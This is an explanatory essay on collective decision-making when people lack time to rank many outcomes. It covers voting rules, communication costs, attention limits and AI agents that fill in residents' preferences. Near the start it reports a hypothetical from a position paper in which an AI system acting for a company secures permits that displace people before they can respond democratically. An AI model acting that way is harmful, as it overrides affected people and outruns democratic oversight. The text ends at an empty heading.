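# Collective choice under limited attention: why people cannot rank every outcome in time, and what happens when agents fill in their preferences

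## The problem and the terms it uses

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can reach one decision when its members want different things. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists apply it to areas such as elections, public budgets and contracts. Most of its methods start from each person's ranking of the possible outcomes, but sometimes there is not enough time to collect these rankings.

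A developer offers to build on a disused industrial site at the edge of a hypothetical town of 20,000 people and gives the town 48 hours to answer. The contract has twelve clauses, which cover noise, water, farmland, payments, lorry traffic, local jobs, building height, lighting, air quality, footpaths, the length of the lease and the clean-up at the end. Each clause has three options. For noise, the developer could run its machinery by day only, by night only or round the clock. For payments, the town could take a lump sum, a yearly fee or a discount on household bills. A complete package contains one option from each clause, so there are more than half a million possible packages. For simplicity, every resident has a vote, including children. During the 48 hours, the developer may replace an option with another.

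*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on fitting AI systems and institutions to what people care about, describes a harsher case of the same kind. An AI system working for a powerful private company secures the permits for an infrastructure project, and the project displaces a large number of people before they can respond by democratic means. The Meaning Alignment Institute's summary of the paper, *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, describes democratic feedback as taking years and AI as evolving in weeks or days. The permit case is hypothetical and the timescales are rough, but the problem facing a town with two days to answer doesn't depend on either being exact.

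### From preferences to a decision

An *outcome* is a complete set of terms that a vote or a negotiation could settle on. Most writers in the field call it an *alternative*. "Machinery by night only" is not an outcome, because it leaves eleven clauses undecided.

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, with no record of why. A *reason* is a consideration that a person takes to count for or against an outcome. Suppose two packages differ only in the noise clause, and a nurse in the town ranks the package with night-time machinery above the one with daytime machinery because she works nights and sleeps by day. A mechanic has the same preference because he hopes for a job on the night shift. Their ballots would show the same ranking but not their different reasons. Edelman and colleagues point out that preference orderings in general record the result of someone's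 reasoning but have no convenient way to show that a person values honesty *because* it enables trust.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the standard framework, in which each person has an ordering of all the outcomes. The ordering is connected, meaning that for any outcomes *x* and *y*, the person ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, or *y* at least as high as *x*, or both, which makes a tie. It is also transitive, so someone who ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, ranks *x* at least as high as *z*. A *profile* is the list of these orderings, one for each person. The town's profile would contain 20,000 rankings, each covering more than half a million packages.

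A *rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns a decision, which may be a single winning outcome, a set of tied winners or a group ranking of all the outcomes. Different rules can return different decisions for the same profile, even a small one. The percentages behind the table come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, applied here to a town with only three packages to consider.

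| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | A | B | C |
| 6,600 | B | C | A |
| 6,600 | C | B | A |

Plurality rule counts only first choices, so package A wins with 6,800 votes, although 13,200 residents put it last. Pairwise majority voting compares the packages two at a time. Package B beats A by 13,200 votes to 6,800 and beats C by 13,400 to 6,600, so B wins. The Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, and B wins again, with 46,600 points against 39,800 for C and 33,600 for A. A council that had collected only first choices, instead of the full profile, could not have known that most residents prefer B to A.

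Arrow's theorem, the best-known result in the field, applies when there are three or more outcomes. It shows that no rule can turn every possible profile into a consistent group ranking while also meeting three conditions: the group ranking respects any preference that everyone shares, it ranks any two outcomes using only people's preferences between those two, and no single person's preferences always decide it. The theorem holds even if the town knows all of its residents' preferences.

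The town's trouble starts earlier than that. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), asked whether a procedure could lead from "a set of known individual tastes" to a pattern of social decisions. In his framework, whoever designs the rule does not yet know what people want, so the rule has to work for every possible profile of preferences. But the framework assumes that the rule will receive some profile, and in the town it receives none. The *bandwidth problem* is this gap between the preference information a decision method needs and what people can supply with the time and effort they have.

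In Arrow's model, an individual compares every possible pair of alternatives before knowing which ones are available. For each pair, the chooser decides which is better or whether they are equal, and keeps the answers consistent. The chooser then learns which options are available and takes the highest-ranked one. This is a demanding task partly because a social state, in Arrow's most precise definition, specifies each person's goods and labour, every productive investment and all collective activity, including the erection of statues to famous men. Arrow offered this as an assumption about rational choice, not as a polling procedure. The town's residents work in the opposite order, first learning what the developer is offering and then having to find out what they think of it.

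*Graph Aggregation* (2016) observes that essentially all classical work on social choice assumes complete preferences, and considers this a particular concern when there are very many alternatives. *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* (2023), which studies how to apply one well-known voting rule with fewer questions, similarly objects to having voters state all their preferences first, because this can take too much of their time when there are as many options as on a film or shopping site.

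A profile may be incomplete because nobody has asked the nurse for her firm view about two packages, or because she has no view, having never thought about them side by side. Theorists can represent a missing view by dropping the requirement that an ordering be connected, so that some pairs stay unranked. *Graph Aggregation* notes that Arrow's theorem, as it stands, does not apply to such orderings. But it also reports a 2009 theorem by Pini and colleagues that if everyone's incomplete ordering still has top or bottom elements, then with three or more alternatives any rule that meets Arrow's conditions is again a dictatorship. Letting residents leave pairs unranked also doesn't help the council decide which package to sign.

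### The argument in premises

The case for thinking that the town is stuck runs as follows.

1. The rule needs each person's preferences over the outcomes.
2. The outcomes are very many, and some of them remain unknown until someone makes an offer.
3. Each person has a limited amount of attention to give to the decision.
4. The deadline is fixed.
5. So the rule cannot get its input in time.

Plurality rule requires only a first choice from each voter, not a full ranking, but a resident still has to search among half a million packages somehow to name the best one. There are also about 26 packages for every resident, so a package could win with only a few votes if first choices spread widely.

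Outcomes that nobody knows in advance cause a separate difficulty. Suppose a retired teacher with nothing else to do finishes her ranking on the first evening. The next morning, the developer withdraws the lump sum and offers shares in the project instead. A third of the packages on her list no longer exist, and she has as many new ones to rank, however diligent she was the night before.

An *attention budget* is the time and effort a person can give to a decision before its deadline. The nurse works two twelve-hour shifts in the 48 hours, sleeps, and looks after two children, which leaves perhaps ninety minutes for the contract. She may also be too tired to use all of that time well. A person's attention seems to run out long before they have considered half a million options. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) cites experiments in which raising the number of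 candidates from three to six made voters put less effort into learning the candidates' positions and rely on arbitrary rules of thumb.

The town could ask for a third day, but the developer decides whether to extend the deadline. Not answering is also a decision, because the offer then lapses and the site stays as it is.

The conclusion follows only if ranking the packages takes more attention than people have, and for some residents it might not. Someone who cares only about payments can describe their ranking of every package in one sentence, though many packages will tie. Someone who would accept round-the-clock noise for a large yearly fee, but not for a lump sum, has to consider combinations of clauses. How serious the town's problem is depends on how many residents have preferences of this second kind.

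### Two responses

One response is to ask people for less, which gives up the premise that the rule needs preferences over all the outcomes. *Elicitation* means asking a person questions to learn their preferences. A council with 48 hours might send each resident ten questions, each a choice between two packages, and then apply a rule that works from partial answers. Every preference the rule uses still comes from the residents. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* considers a setting where the "candidates" are opinions, and there may be so many that asking every voter about every one can be infeasible. The difficulty is choosing the questions, since ten questions about lighting would teach the council nothing about residents' preferences on water. Edelman and colleagues note that the possible comparisons are endless, so anyone who wants to learn what a person values has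 to select a tiny subset of them. They argue that nobody can select well without some prior idea of what values are and how they relate to each other.

The other response is to leave the rule as it is and have software supply the preferences that people did not. *Extrapolation* is predicting a person's preference about an outcome they never considered from what they chose or said before. Two years ago, in a consultation on roadworks, the nurse voted for digging at night. From that vote a program could predict that she would rank a package with night-time machinery above one with daytime machinery, even if she had never opened the contract. A *representative agent* is software that speaks, negotiates or votes for a person or a population on extrapolated preferences. The town might run 20,000 of them, one for each resident, and pass their rankings to the rule. It might instead run a single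 agent that bargains with the developer on behalf of everyone and answers each new offer within minutes. (Economists use the same phrase for an average household in their models, which is something else entirely.)

Social choice theory already uses prior knowledge of people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the more a designer knows about them beforehand, the fewer profiles the rule has to handle. Extrapolation goes further, because the town acts on one predicted profile as though the residents had filled it in themselves. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the predictions are right and what the town can do about the wrong ones.

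Edelman and colleagues mention generative social choice, a line of work that generalises from people's preferences. An AI regulator could use it to respond faster by guessing what the population it represents would approve. They call this only part of a solution, because agents that extrapolate from previous preferences lack accountability (nobody can make them justify what they did and face consequences for it) and because such frameworks assume that preferences are static. They argue this briefly and do not test it.

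Static preferences can become outdated. Suppose the nurse moved to day shifts last month. Her vote on the roadworks is still on file, but the reason for it no longer applies, and an agent that works from the vote alone will now favour night-time roadworks that keep her awake. Edelman and colleagues propose giving agents a "thick model of value", a structured representation of what a person cares about that includes reasons and the relations between them. If the record included "sleeps by day", the agent could check this reason against her new hours, provided someone had told it about them.

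## The number of possible outcomes and the cost of ranking them

A contract with twelve clauses and three options for each clause has 3¹², or 531,441, possible packages. A thirteenth clause with three options would add a few lines to the contract and triple the number of packages to about 1.6 million.

A resident who wanted to rank all the packages could compare them two at a time. There are about 141 billion pairs, but because her preferences are transitive, her answers about some pairs settle most of the others. Leaving ties aside, *m* packages have *m*! possible orders (*m* factorial, which is *m* × (*m* − 1) × ... × 1). In the worst case, each answer at best halves the number of orders that still fit what she has said, so she has to answer at least log₂(*m*!) questions. Three packages have six orders, and log₂ 6 is about 2.6, so two questions may not be enough, but three always are. For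 531,441 packages, the minimum is about 9.3 million questions, which would take almost three years at ten seconds each without a break.

Ten seconds is a short time to compare two twelve-clause contracts. At this speed the nurse could answer 540 questions in her ninety minutes, enough by the same formula to rank about a hundred packages.

### Sending an answer and finding one

Naming a favourite looks much easier than ranking every package. If the council numbers the packages, a resident can send the number of her favourite in 20 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Nineteen bits can distinguish only 524,288 packages, which is slightly too few. The favourites of all 20,000 residents would fit into 50 kilobytes. Even their complete rankings, at about 23 gigabytes, would fit on an ordinary phone.

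So the residents could easily send their preferences if they had them. The *communication cost* of an answer is the number of bits a person has to send, and the *evaluation cost* is the thinking they have to do first. A resident with no shortcut finds her favourite package by comparing two, keeping the better one and comparing it with the next. Each comparison eliminates one package, so she needs 531,440 comparisons. At ten seconds each, she would need about two months to produce a 20-bit message.

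A negotiator also needs to know more than a favourite. Suppose the retired teacher's favourite package includes daytime-only machinery and a yearly fee, and the developer refuses it. Her agent has to decide whether to give way on the noise or on the fee, and her 20 bits contain nothing about that. The agent could go back to her after every refusal, but each time she would have to search for the best remaining package. She could instead rank enough packages in advance to cover all the developer's refusals, but she doesn't know how many there will be.

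### What structure saves

Most people can take a shortcut by thinking about the parts of a package separately. Suppose the value a resident places on an option in one clause does not depend on the other clauses. She can then give each option a score, and the value of a package to her is the sum of its twelve scores. If she sets one option in each clause at zero and scores the other two against it, 24 numbers describe her preferences completely. With those numbers, an agent can compare any two packages by addition, including packages she has never looked at.

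Some clauses probably interact. For example, a tall building may bother her more if its lights stay on all night. Twelve clauses form 66 pairs, and each pair needs four extra numbers, one for each combination of non-baseline options. This adds 264 numbers to the original 24. Allowing for interactions among three clauses at a time adds another 1,760. If any set of clauses may interact, she needs one number for every package except the baseline.

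| What the description allows for | Numbers per resident |
|---|---|
| Independent clauses | 24 |
| Interactions between pairs of clauses | 288 |
| Interactions among up to three clauses | 2,048 |
| Any interaction at all | 531,440 |

Structure also helps when the offer changes. If the developer replaces one payment option with another, 177,147 new packages appear. A resident with independent clauses has to supply one new score, and a resident with interactions between pairs has to supply 23. A council that knows nothing about the structure of people's preferences can't use the ballots it has already collected to rule out any of the new packages. Endriss's lecture slides *Information and Communication in Voting* (2010) consider a plan that becomes available after voting has started. Under the Borda count, a new plan can always still win, because every voter might put it first.

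Scores are hard for people to give, though. The nurse would have to say how much she prefers night-time machinery to daytime machinery, on the same scale she uses for a larger payment. Picking a favourite option within each clause is easier. Choosing the best of three options takes two comparisons, so she could finish all twelve clauses with 24 comparisons, in four minutes. If her ranking of the options in each clause doesn't depend on the rest of the contract, her preferences are *separable*, and her twelve favourite options together make up her favourite package. But even with a full ranking within every clause, an agent couldn't work out whether she would rather have her favourite noise option with her least favourite payment or the other way round, and much of a negotiation consists of such trade-offs.

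### Preferences that depend on other clauses

People can often say what a preference depends on. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the common example of a diner who, all else being equal, prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, stores such statements. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, define it as a graph in which each feature of an outcome is a node. Arrows run into a node from the features that affect how the person ranks its values, and a table at the node gives one ranking for each combination of those features' values. "All else being equal" means that each ranking compares only outcomes that differ in that one feature.

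Two clauses of the contract are enough to show how this works. Suppose the payment is either a yearly fee or a lump sum, the machinery runs either by day or round the clock, and the fee rises with the number of hours it runs. A shopkeeper always prefers the fee to the lump sum. If the town gets the fee, he prefers machinery round the clock, because it brings in more money. If it gets the lump sum, he prefers machinery by day. His CP-net has one arrow, from payment to noise, and it ranks all four packages:

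1. yearly fee, round the clock
2. yearly fee, by day
3. lump sum, by day
4. lump sum, round the clock

Each package differs from the one below it in a single clause, so each step in his ranking follows from one of his statements. Such statements don't always produce a complete ranking. His neighbour prefers the fee to the lump sum and daytime machinery to round-the-clock machinery, whatever the other clause contains. Her best package is the fee with daytime machinery and her worst is the lump sum with round-the-clock machinery, but her statements don't determine how she ranks the two in between.

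*Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that an agent can find the best package in a CP-net in time proportional to the size of the network, as long as the arrows form no loops. The agent starts with the clauses that depend on no others, picks its favourite option in each, and follows the arrows to the rest. Working out whether one given package beats another is NP-hard even without loops, so no known method is fast in every case. A negotiator faces this problem whenever it compares a new offer with the last one. A computer could still search through half a million packages, but a contract with fifty clauses might have too many to search.

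A CP-net saves less work the more arrows it has. A clause that depends on one other clause needs three rankings, one for each option of that clause. If it depends on all eleven others, it needs 177,147, one for each combination of their options.

If the council wrongly assumes that preferences on different clauses are independent, it will misread some people. For example, no fixed scores for the noise options can fit the shopkeeper, because he prefers round-the-clock machinery under the yearly fee and daytime machinery under the lump sum. If the council records that he prefers round-the-clock machinery, it will be wrong about him in all 59,049 pairs of packages that include the lump sum and differ only in whether the machinery runs by day or round the clock. The council wouldn't discover the error from a form with a separate question for each clause, because he couldn't explain there that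 his choice on noise depends on the payment.

### Voting one clause at a time

The town could avoid packages by holding a separate vote on each clause and signing whatever combination results. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that when people vote yes or no on three propositions, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest people voted for, and with just three voters it can be one that nobody voted for.

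| | Proposition 1 | Proposition 2 | Proposition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second voter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third voter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This may be harmless. In a manuscript on the same paradox, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker caution that even when a combination is nobody's first choice, there may be no other combination that most voters prefer to it. If the propositions are independent and each voter cares about all three equally, three yeses give every voter two of their three wishes. For each combination on the ballots, two of the three voters would then rank three yeses above it.

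Voting on each proposition separately gives much worse results if the propositions interact. Suppose they are three demands the town might make of the developer: a lower building, no lorries at night and a larger clean-up fund. All three voters want a deal, and all believe that the developer will accept two demands but walk away from three. Each votes for the two demands they care about most, and each chooses a different pair. Every demand therefore passes by two votes to one, and the town makes all three, which every voter would have ranked last.

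Brams and colleagues also prove that voting proposition by proposition is equivalent to a points system. Each ballot gives a combination one point for every proposition on which they agree and subtracts one for every disagreement, and the combination with the most points wins. In the example, three yeses get three points and each combination on the ballots gets one. The count therefore treats all voters as having independent preferences and caring about each proposition equally, although the ballot doesn't ask whether they do.

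Something similar happened in November 1990, when Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues examined the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County and found that none had voted for the combination that won there. This is not very surprising, since there were more than 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. Their result for three related environmental bond measures on the same ballot is more striking, because there were only eight possible combinations. The winner was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6% of voters had chosen. It was fifth in popularity, far behind three yeses (26%) and three noes (25%). The ballots do not show how voters ranked the combinations they didn't choose, so many may have been content with this result.

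Scarsini (1998), in *A strong paradox of multiple elections*, shows that the winning package and every package sufficiently close to it can all receive no votes. Voting on whole packages would avoid this paradox, but the votes might spread very thinly. The most common ballot on the 28 propositions in Los Angeles county abstained on every one, and only 1.75% of voters cast it.

### The bits that voting rules need

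If the town does vote on whole packages, how much its residents have to report depends on the voting rule. In *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, de Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026) define a rule's *communication complexity* as the number of bits voters have to send in the worst case, under the best possible procedure for questioning them. The procedure can work in stages and skip questions whose answers no longer matter, but it must find the exact winner for every possible profile. The definition ignores messages sent to the voters, since a computer usually sends those. They argue that communication matters more in practice than computing time because the burden falls on people, who may answer carelessly or give up if it is too great.

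Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, worked out how this cost grows for eleven rules, though their results are incomplete for two. The table shows the growth rates, without constant factors, for four of the rules with *n* voters and *m* outcomes.

| Rule | What voters report in the worst case | Growth in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | One favourite | *n* log *m* |
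| Instant-runoff voting | A new favourite whenever the old one drops out | *n* (log *m*)² |
| Approval voting | Yes or no to every outcome | *nm* |
| Borda count | A complete ranking | *nm* log *m* |

For the town, plurality needs about 400,000 bits in total. Approval voting needs about 10.6 billion bits if every resident marks every package. The Borda count needs about 187 billion bits if residents send in complete rankings, and Conitzer and Sandholm's result means that no order of questions can make this total grow more slowly in the worst case.

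They prove such limits with a *fooling set*, a collection of profiles that all have the same winner but in which any two can be mixed to produce a different winner. A mixture takes some voters' rankings from one profile and the other voters' rankings from the second. De Panafieu and colleagues give an example with six voters and three candidates, in which two profiles elect the same candidate but moving one voter's ranking from one profile into the other elects someone else. Voters answer from their own rankings, so if a procedure got exactly the same answers from two profiles, it would also get those answers from any mixture of them. It would then declare the same winner for every mixture, which is wrong for at least one mixture of any two profiles in a fooling set. A correct procedure therefore needs a different set of answers for each profile in the fooling set, so the number of bits must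 be at least log₂ of the number of profiles.

Instant-runoff voting requires much less communication than the Borda count, although its textbook description also begins with a full ranking from every voter. The count repeatedly removes the outcome with the fewest first choices and moves its supporters to their next favourites, until one outcome has a majority. In Conitzer and Sandholm's procedure, everyone names a favourite, and after each removal only the supporters of the removed outcome name a new one. Because that outcome had the fewest supporters, at most one voter in *k* has to answer when *k* outcomes remain. For the town, this comes to fewer than ten further answers per resident on average over the whole count. De Panafieu and colleagues proved in 2026 that no procedure for instant-runoff voting can make the required communication grow more slowly. The town would have difficulty with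 the number of rounds, since up to 20,000 packages could have a supporter at the start. To finish in 48 hours, the council might have to hold a round about every nine seconds.

Other procedures reduce the number of rounds by asking voters for more in each. In *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026), every voter first names a favourite and then ranks short lists drawn from everyone's favourites. If there are *s* different favourites and *r* rounds, the length of these lists grows in proportion to *s*^(1/(*r* − 1)). With 20,000 different favourites, the lists would have about twelve packages each over five rounds, or about 140 over three. This is a different voting rule from instant-runoff voting, designed to limit how far the winner can fall short of the best outcome, so it may not choose the same package.

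Under plurality, the instant-runoff procedure and *Tree Plurality Veto*, each resident must first name a favourite among all the packages, which could take two months of comparisons. A rule that requires little communication can therefore still take far more time than people have.

### Prices for bundles of items

Economists have a related result about dividing items between two parties. Suppose the developer offers several benefits, such as a minibus, a sports pitch and a workshop, to be divided between the town and a neighbouring village. Each side can put a money value on any bundle of benefits, and one side can compensate the other in cash. The aim is to find the division with the highest total value. With *L* benefits there are 2^*L* − 1 non-empty bundles, which is 4,095 for twelve benefits and more than a billion for thirty.

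*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that any procedure that always finds the best division must also reveal prices that support it, meaning prices at which each side, choosing freely, would pick the bundle it receives. When the two sides' values could be anything, every bundle needs its own price. In the hardest cases, the town would gain from each bundle exactly what the village would lose by giving it up, so every division has the same total value. If the town valued one bundle slightly more, giving it that bundle would become the only best division. A procedure can rule this out for a bundle only by determining what that bundle is worth.

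Settling for less than the best allocation doesn't help much. With two bidders, selling all the items as a single lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the greatest possible value. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing any larger share with 40 items would require the bidders to send about 138 billion bits in the worst case, which they estimate would take 164 years of continuous typing.

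The proof assumes that both sides answer honestly, so this much communication is needed even when nobody tries to cheat. It also assumes that each side cares only about its own bundle and that nobody knows anything in advance about how the items combine. The last assumption matters most. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, 40 items need only 40 prices, and the same is true if the items are substitutes in a certain technical sense. If all that is known is that each extra item adds less value than the one before, finding the exact best division still takes an exponential amount of communication.

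The figures don't apply directly to the contract, because all the residents get the same package, while each bidder gets a separate bundle. But in both problems, most of the effort comes from allowing for every way the parts might interact.

### How much the worst cases prove

The results on voting rules, and most of those on bundles, concern the worst case: for any procedure, some set of preferences makes the burden large. They don't show that the residents of a particular town have such preferences. Nisan and Segal also prove that the burden can be exponential on average, but only for certain probability distributions, which they "do not claim to be realistic". They compare their result to Arrow's theorem, which left real institutions useful and led researchers to study how particular ones perform when preferences are less varied. They hope that auction designers will do the same.

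Voting theory has an example of how much this can help. Preferences are *single-peaked* when the outcomes lie along a line and each person likes an outcome less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Residents' views on the height of a building might look like this. De Panafieu and colleagues show that for such preferences, the effort required for instant-runoff voting grows only at the same rate as for plurality. Preferences over packages of twelve clauses are unlikely to have this structure.

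In the town, the time a resident needs to rank the outcomes depends on how many clauses they care about. Someone who cares about three clauses has 27 combinations to rank, however the clauses interact. That takes at least 94 comparisons in the worst case, or about 16 minutes at ten seconds each. Four clauses have 81 combinations, which take a little over an hour, and five have 243, which take more than four hours. The nurse's ninety minutes would be enough for four clauses but not for five. The council could first ask residents which clauses matter to them. This would take each person a few minutes and show how many residents have more combinations to rank than they have time for.

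## What people can attend to before a deadline

Ninety minutes is enough for the nurse to rank the combinations of four clauses only if she already knows what she thinks of the options, and many residents won't know. A resident who tells the council nothing about a clause may have a preference but no time to report it, may need to study the clause before she can form one, or may never have thought about it. A representative agent can fill in an answer in all three cases, but the answer is worth much more in some than in others.

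The clean-up clause shows the difference. When the lease ends, the developer will remove the polluted soil, cover it with clay, or pay the town a fixed sum and leave the clean-up to the council.

A lorry driver has campaigned for years to have the soil removed, but he is abroad for the whole 48 hours, so his preference is *unstated*. An agent with access to his letters to the council would probably predict removal, and he could confirm this when he got home.

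A farmer draws water from a well below the site. He wants clean water but doesn't know whether clay would keep the pollution in. He could settle the question by spending an hour with the engineers' survey, but it is lambing season and he doesn't have time, so his preference is *unstudied*. An agent could read the survey and predict his conclusion, though it would have to guess how he would weigh a small risk of a leak against a larger yearly fee. The council could check the guess later by giving him the survey and asking him.

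A student who rents a room in the town has never considered what should happen to the site in thirty years. She says yes if the council asks whether the developer should clean up its own mess, and also if it asks whether the town should take the money and decide later. Her preference is *absent*. An agent might predict that she would choose removal because other students did, but she has no view for the prediction to match. The agent's invented answer still gets the same weight in the count as the lorry driver's.

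Schneier's 2023 essay *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* describes the ballot as a bottleneck that forces a voter's detailed views into a few options. He imagines a phone that votes continually on issues large and small, according to its owner's wishes. This would suit the lorry driver, who already has views and only needs a way to express them. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) also addresses the farmer's problem, suggesting that agents could eventually predict how small investors would vote if they had far more time and knowledge. It proposes checking these predictions against investors' real votes on existing proposals. That would test whether an agent can predict what investors say now. To test predictions of what they would say after study, someone would have to get a sample of them to study the proposals.

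### Why people leave the contract unread

Even a resident with a free evening may have good reason not to study the contract. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters gain little from becoming well informed, because one vote rarely changes the result. Staying uninformed for this reason is called *rational ignorance*.

Suppose the town holds a yes-or-no vote on the developer's final package, and the right decision is worth £1,000 to the nurse. Without reading the contract, she has an even chance of voting for the side that is better for her. Reading it would take ninety minutes and make her certain which side that is. Her vote changes the result only if the other 19,999 residents split almost exactly in half. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of such a split is about 1 in 177. Reading the contract is then worth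 £1,000 × ½ × 1/177 to her, or about £2.80. If each of the others votes yes with a probability of 51%, the chance of such a split falls to about 1 in 9,500 and the value of reading to about 5p. In practice, she doesn't know this probability. If she thinks it could equally well be anything from 45% to 55%, the chance that her vote changes the result is about 1 in 2,000 and reading is worth about 25p.

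The result changes if she cares about her neighbours. If the right decision is worth £1,000 to every resident, the same 1 in 2,000 chance makes her reading worth £5,000 to the town. A public-spirited resident could therefore have good reason to study the contract, at least when the vote might be close.

Rational ignorance treats learning as a choice of whether to read the contract. In the theory of *rational inattention*, which the economist Christopher Sims developed in 2003, people choose how much to learn and about what. Information that is free to obtain, such as a contract on the council's website, can still take effort to absorb.

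*Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters* (Matějka and Tabellini, 2021) applies this idea to elections. In its model, two candidates who care only about winning each commit to a set of policies, and voters receive noisy signals about them. More precise signals require more attention. Voters attend most closely where they would lose the most by missing a departure from the policy they expected, and candidates then favour the voters who are watching. People with extreme views and members of small groups therefore have more influence than they would if everyone were fully informed. Voters attend least to policies that affect everyone alike, because they expect candidates to set these close to what everyone wants. The model predicts too little spending on public goods and too many favours for particular groups.

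If the developer needed a majority in the town, it would have similar incentives. The forty households on the access road might study the lorry clause closely, while hardly anyone checked the air-quality clause, which affects all 20,000 residents. The comparison is imperfect because the developer also wants to save money, so residents would be unwise to assume that it has set the air-quality terms close to what they want.

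There is good evidence that attention depends on what is at stake. In California's local elections, officials draw lots to set the alphabetical order of the candidates. Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, examined 23,000 of these elections and found that being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by 1.51 percentage points on average. The advantage was close to zero for mayors but reached about 4 points for less prominent offices, such as school superintendent. When five or more candidates were running, the last one listed gained votes too. The difficulty and benefits of getting informed explained about half of the difference in attention between offices. Even for the offices voters cared least about, only about one voter in twenty seems to have attended to nothing but the order of the names.

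### Tired voters and missing ones

Attention also declines with use. In *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) studied a natural experiment in San Diego County, using data from 1992 to 2002. The same contest appeared at different points on the ballot because some areas had more local contests than others. For example, voters in a precinct with a state senate race saw every statewide proposition one place later than voters in a precinct without one. Voters who had already made more decisions were more likely to abstain, vote for the status quo or pick the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this *choice fatigue*, abstentions would have fallen by 8%, and 6% of the propositions would have passed instead of failing.

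The effect of each extra decision is small. *Ballot order effects in direct democracy elections* (Matsusaka, 2016) cites an estimate from San Diego of 0.12% fewer favourable votes for each place further down the ballot. At that rate, the last of twelve clauses would get a little over 1% fewer favourable votes than the first. Matsusaka's own analysis found no such effect in Texas, where officials assigned positions by lot to 240 propositions between 1986 and 2015. The correlation between position and approval was −0.01. The two results may be compatible, because the extra contests in San Diego moved the whole block of propositions down the ballot, while the Texas lottery only changed the order within the block.

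In Texas, the length of the ballot seemed to matter more. Each additional proposition was associated with 0.40% fewer votes in favour, but ballot length wasn't randomly assigned, so long ballots may have differed in other ways. Wording may matter too. *Participation in Direct Legislation*, an analysis of individual ballots from Los Angeles County, found that voters were more likely to vote on propositions that were easier to read. These elections don't show what would happen to someone who answered 540 questions about a contract in one evening, and the small effects found in them may not be a good guide.

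When votes are frequent, many people don't take part. Some large fund managers now let small investors influence how the fund votes its shares in company elections. Investors pick one of several ready-made voting policies, such as one that gives weight to environmental aims, and the manager applies it to each proposal. Fulay and colleagues report that only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. They point out that most small investors lack the time to study hundreds of proposals a year and hold too small a stake to make the effort worthwhile. But the pilot asked investors only to choose a policy, so the burden of studying every proposal can't be the whole explanation. Some may have been content to leave the voting to the manager.

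People who take part can differ from those who don't. Kosters, in *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination*, cites survey data showing that 9% of Americans had attended a public meeting about a local issue in the year to September 2023. He also cites a study of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns, where participants were more likely to be older and male, to own their homes and to be longtime residents. If the town held a meeting on the contract, the retired teacher could easily attend and the nurse probably could not. Kosters would give a busy parent an agent that summarises a proposal and the main arguments in ten minutes. A good summary of the engineers' survey might let the farmer reach his own conclusion, so an agent would not have to predict it.

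### Answers that change with the question

If someone has no preference on an issue, more time or a better summary won't recover one. For *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) used interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Only about 13 people in 20 took the same side of an issue in successive interviews (a figure repeated in the Caracas Chronicles blog post *Philip Converse*, 2007), compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tosses. Answers were also almost as consistent over four years as over two, whereas gradual changes of mind should have made them less consistent over the longer period. Converse concluded that many people had no real view and had answered almost at random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

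A simple model shows how many people this could involve. Suppose 30% of people have fixed views and always give the same answer, while everyone else tosses a coin. If everyone is asked twice, 65% would repeat their answer, because half of the other 70% would do so by luck.

The model does not allow for people with weak views. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply that uses the same interviews, rejects the thesis that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans have true attitudes. It argues that a person's answers can vary over time without being random. For example, someone who slightly prefers removing the soil might choose the clay cover on a day when she is worried about money. If the council asked her several times, her answers would probably show which option she preferred, while the student's answers would mostly depend on the council's wording.

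How a question is asked can affect people's answers even when they understand the options. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose between the bets in each pair and later named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of 173 participants, 127 asked a higher price for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. One explanation is that choosing makes people think about the chance of winning, while naming a price makes them think about the amount. On this view, people construct at least some of their preferences while they answer.

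The same could happen with the clean-up clause. A resident might choose soil removal over a fixed payment, but put a higher price on the payment because it is already in pounds. An agent that had learned from her choices would then predict that she prefers removal, and one that had learned from her prices would predict the reverse. Each could be right about how she would answer the kind of question it had learned from. But the two bets in each pair were worth nearly the same, so the experiment isn't evidence that people would reverse their preference between a good package and a terrible one.

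### When the offer keeps changing

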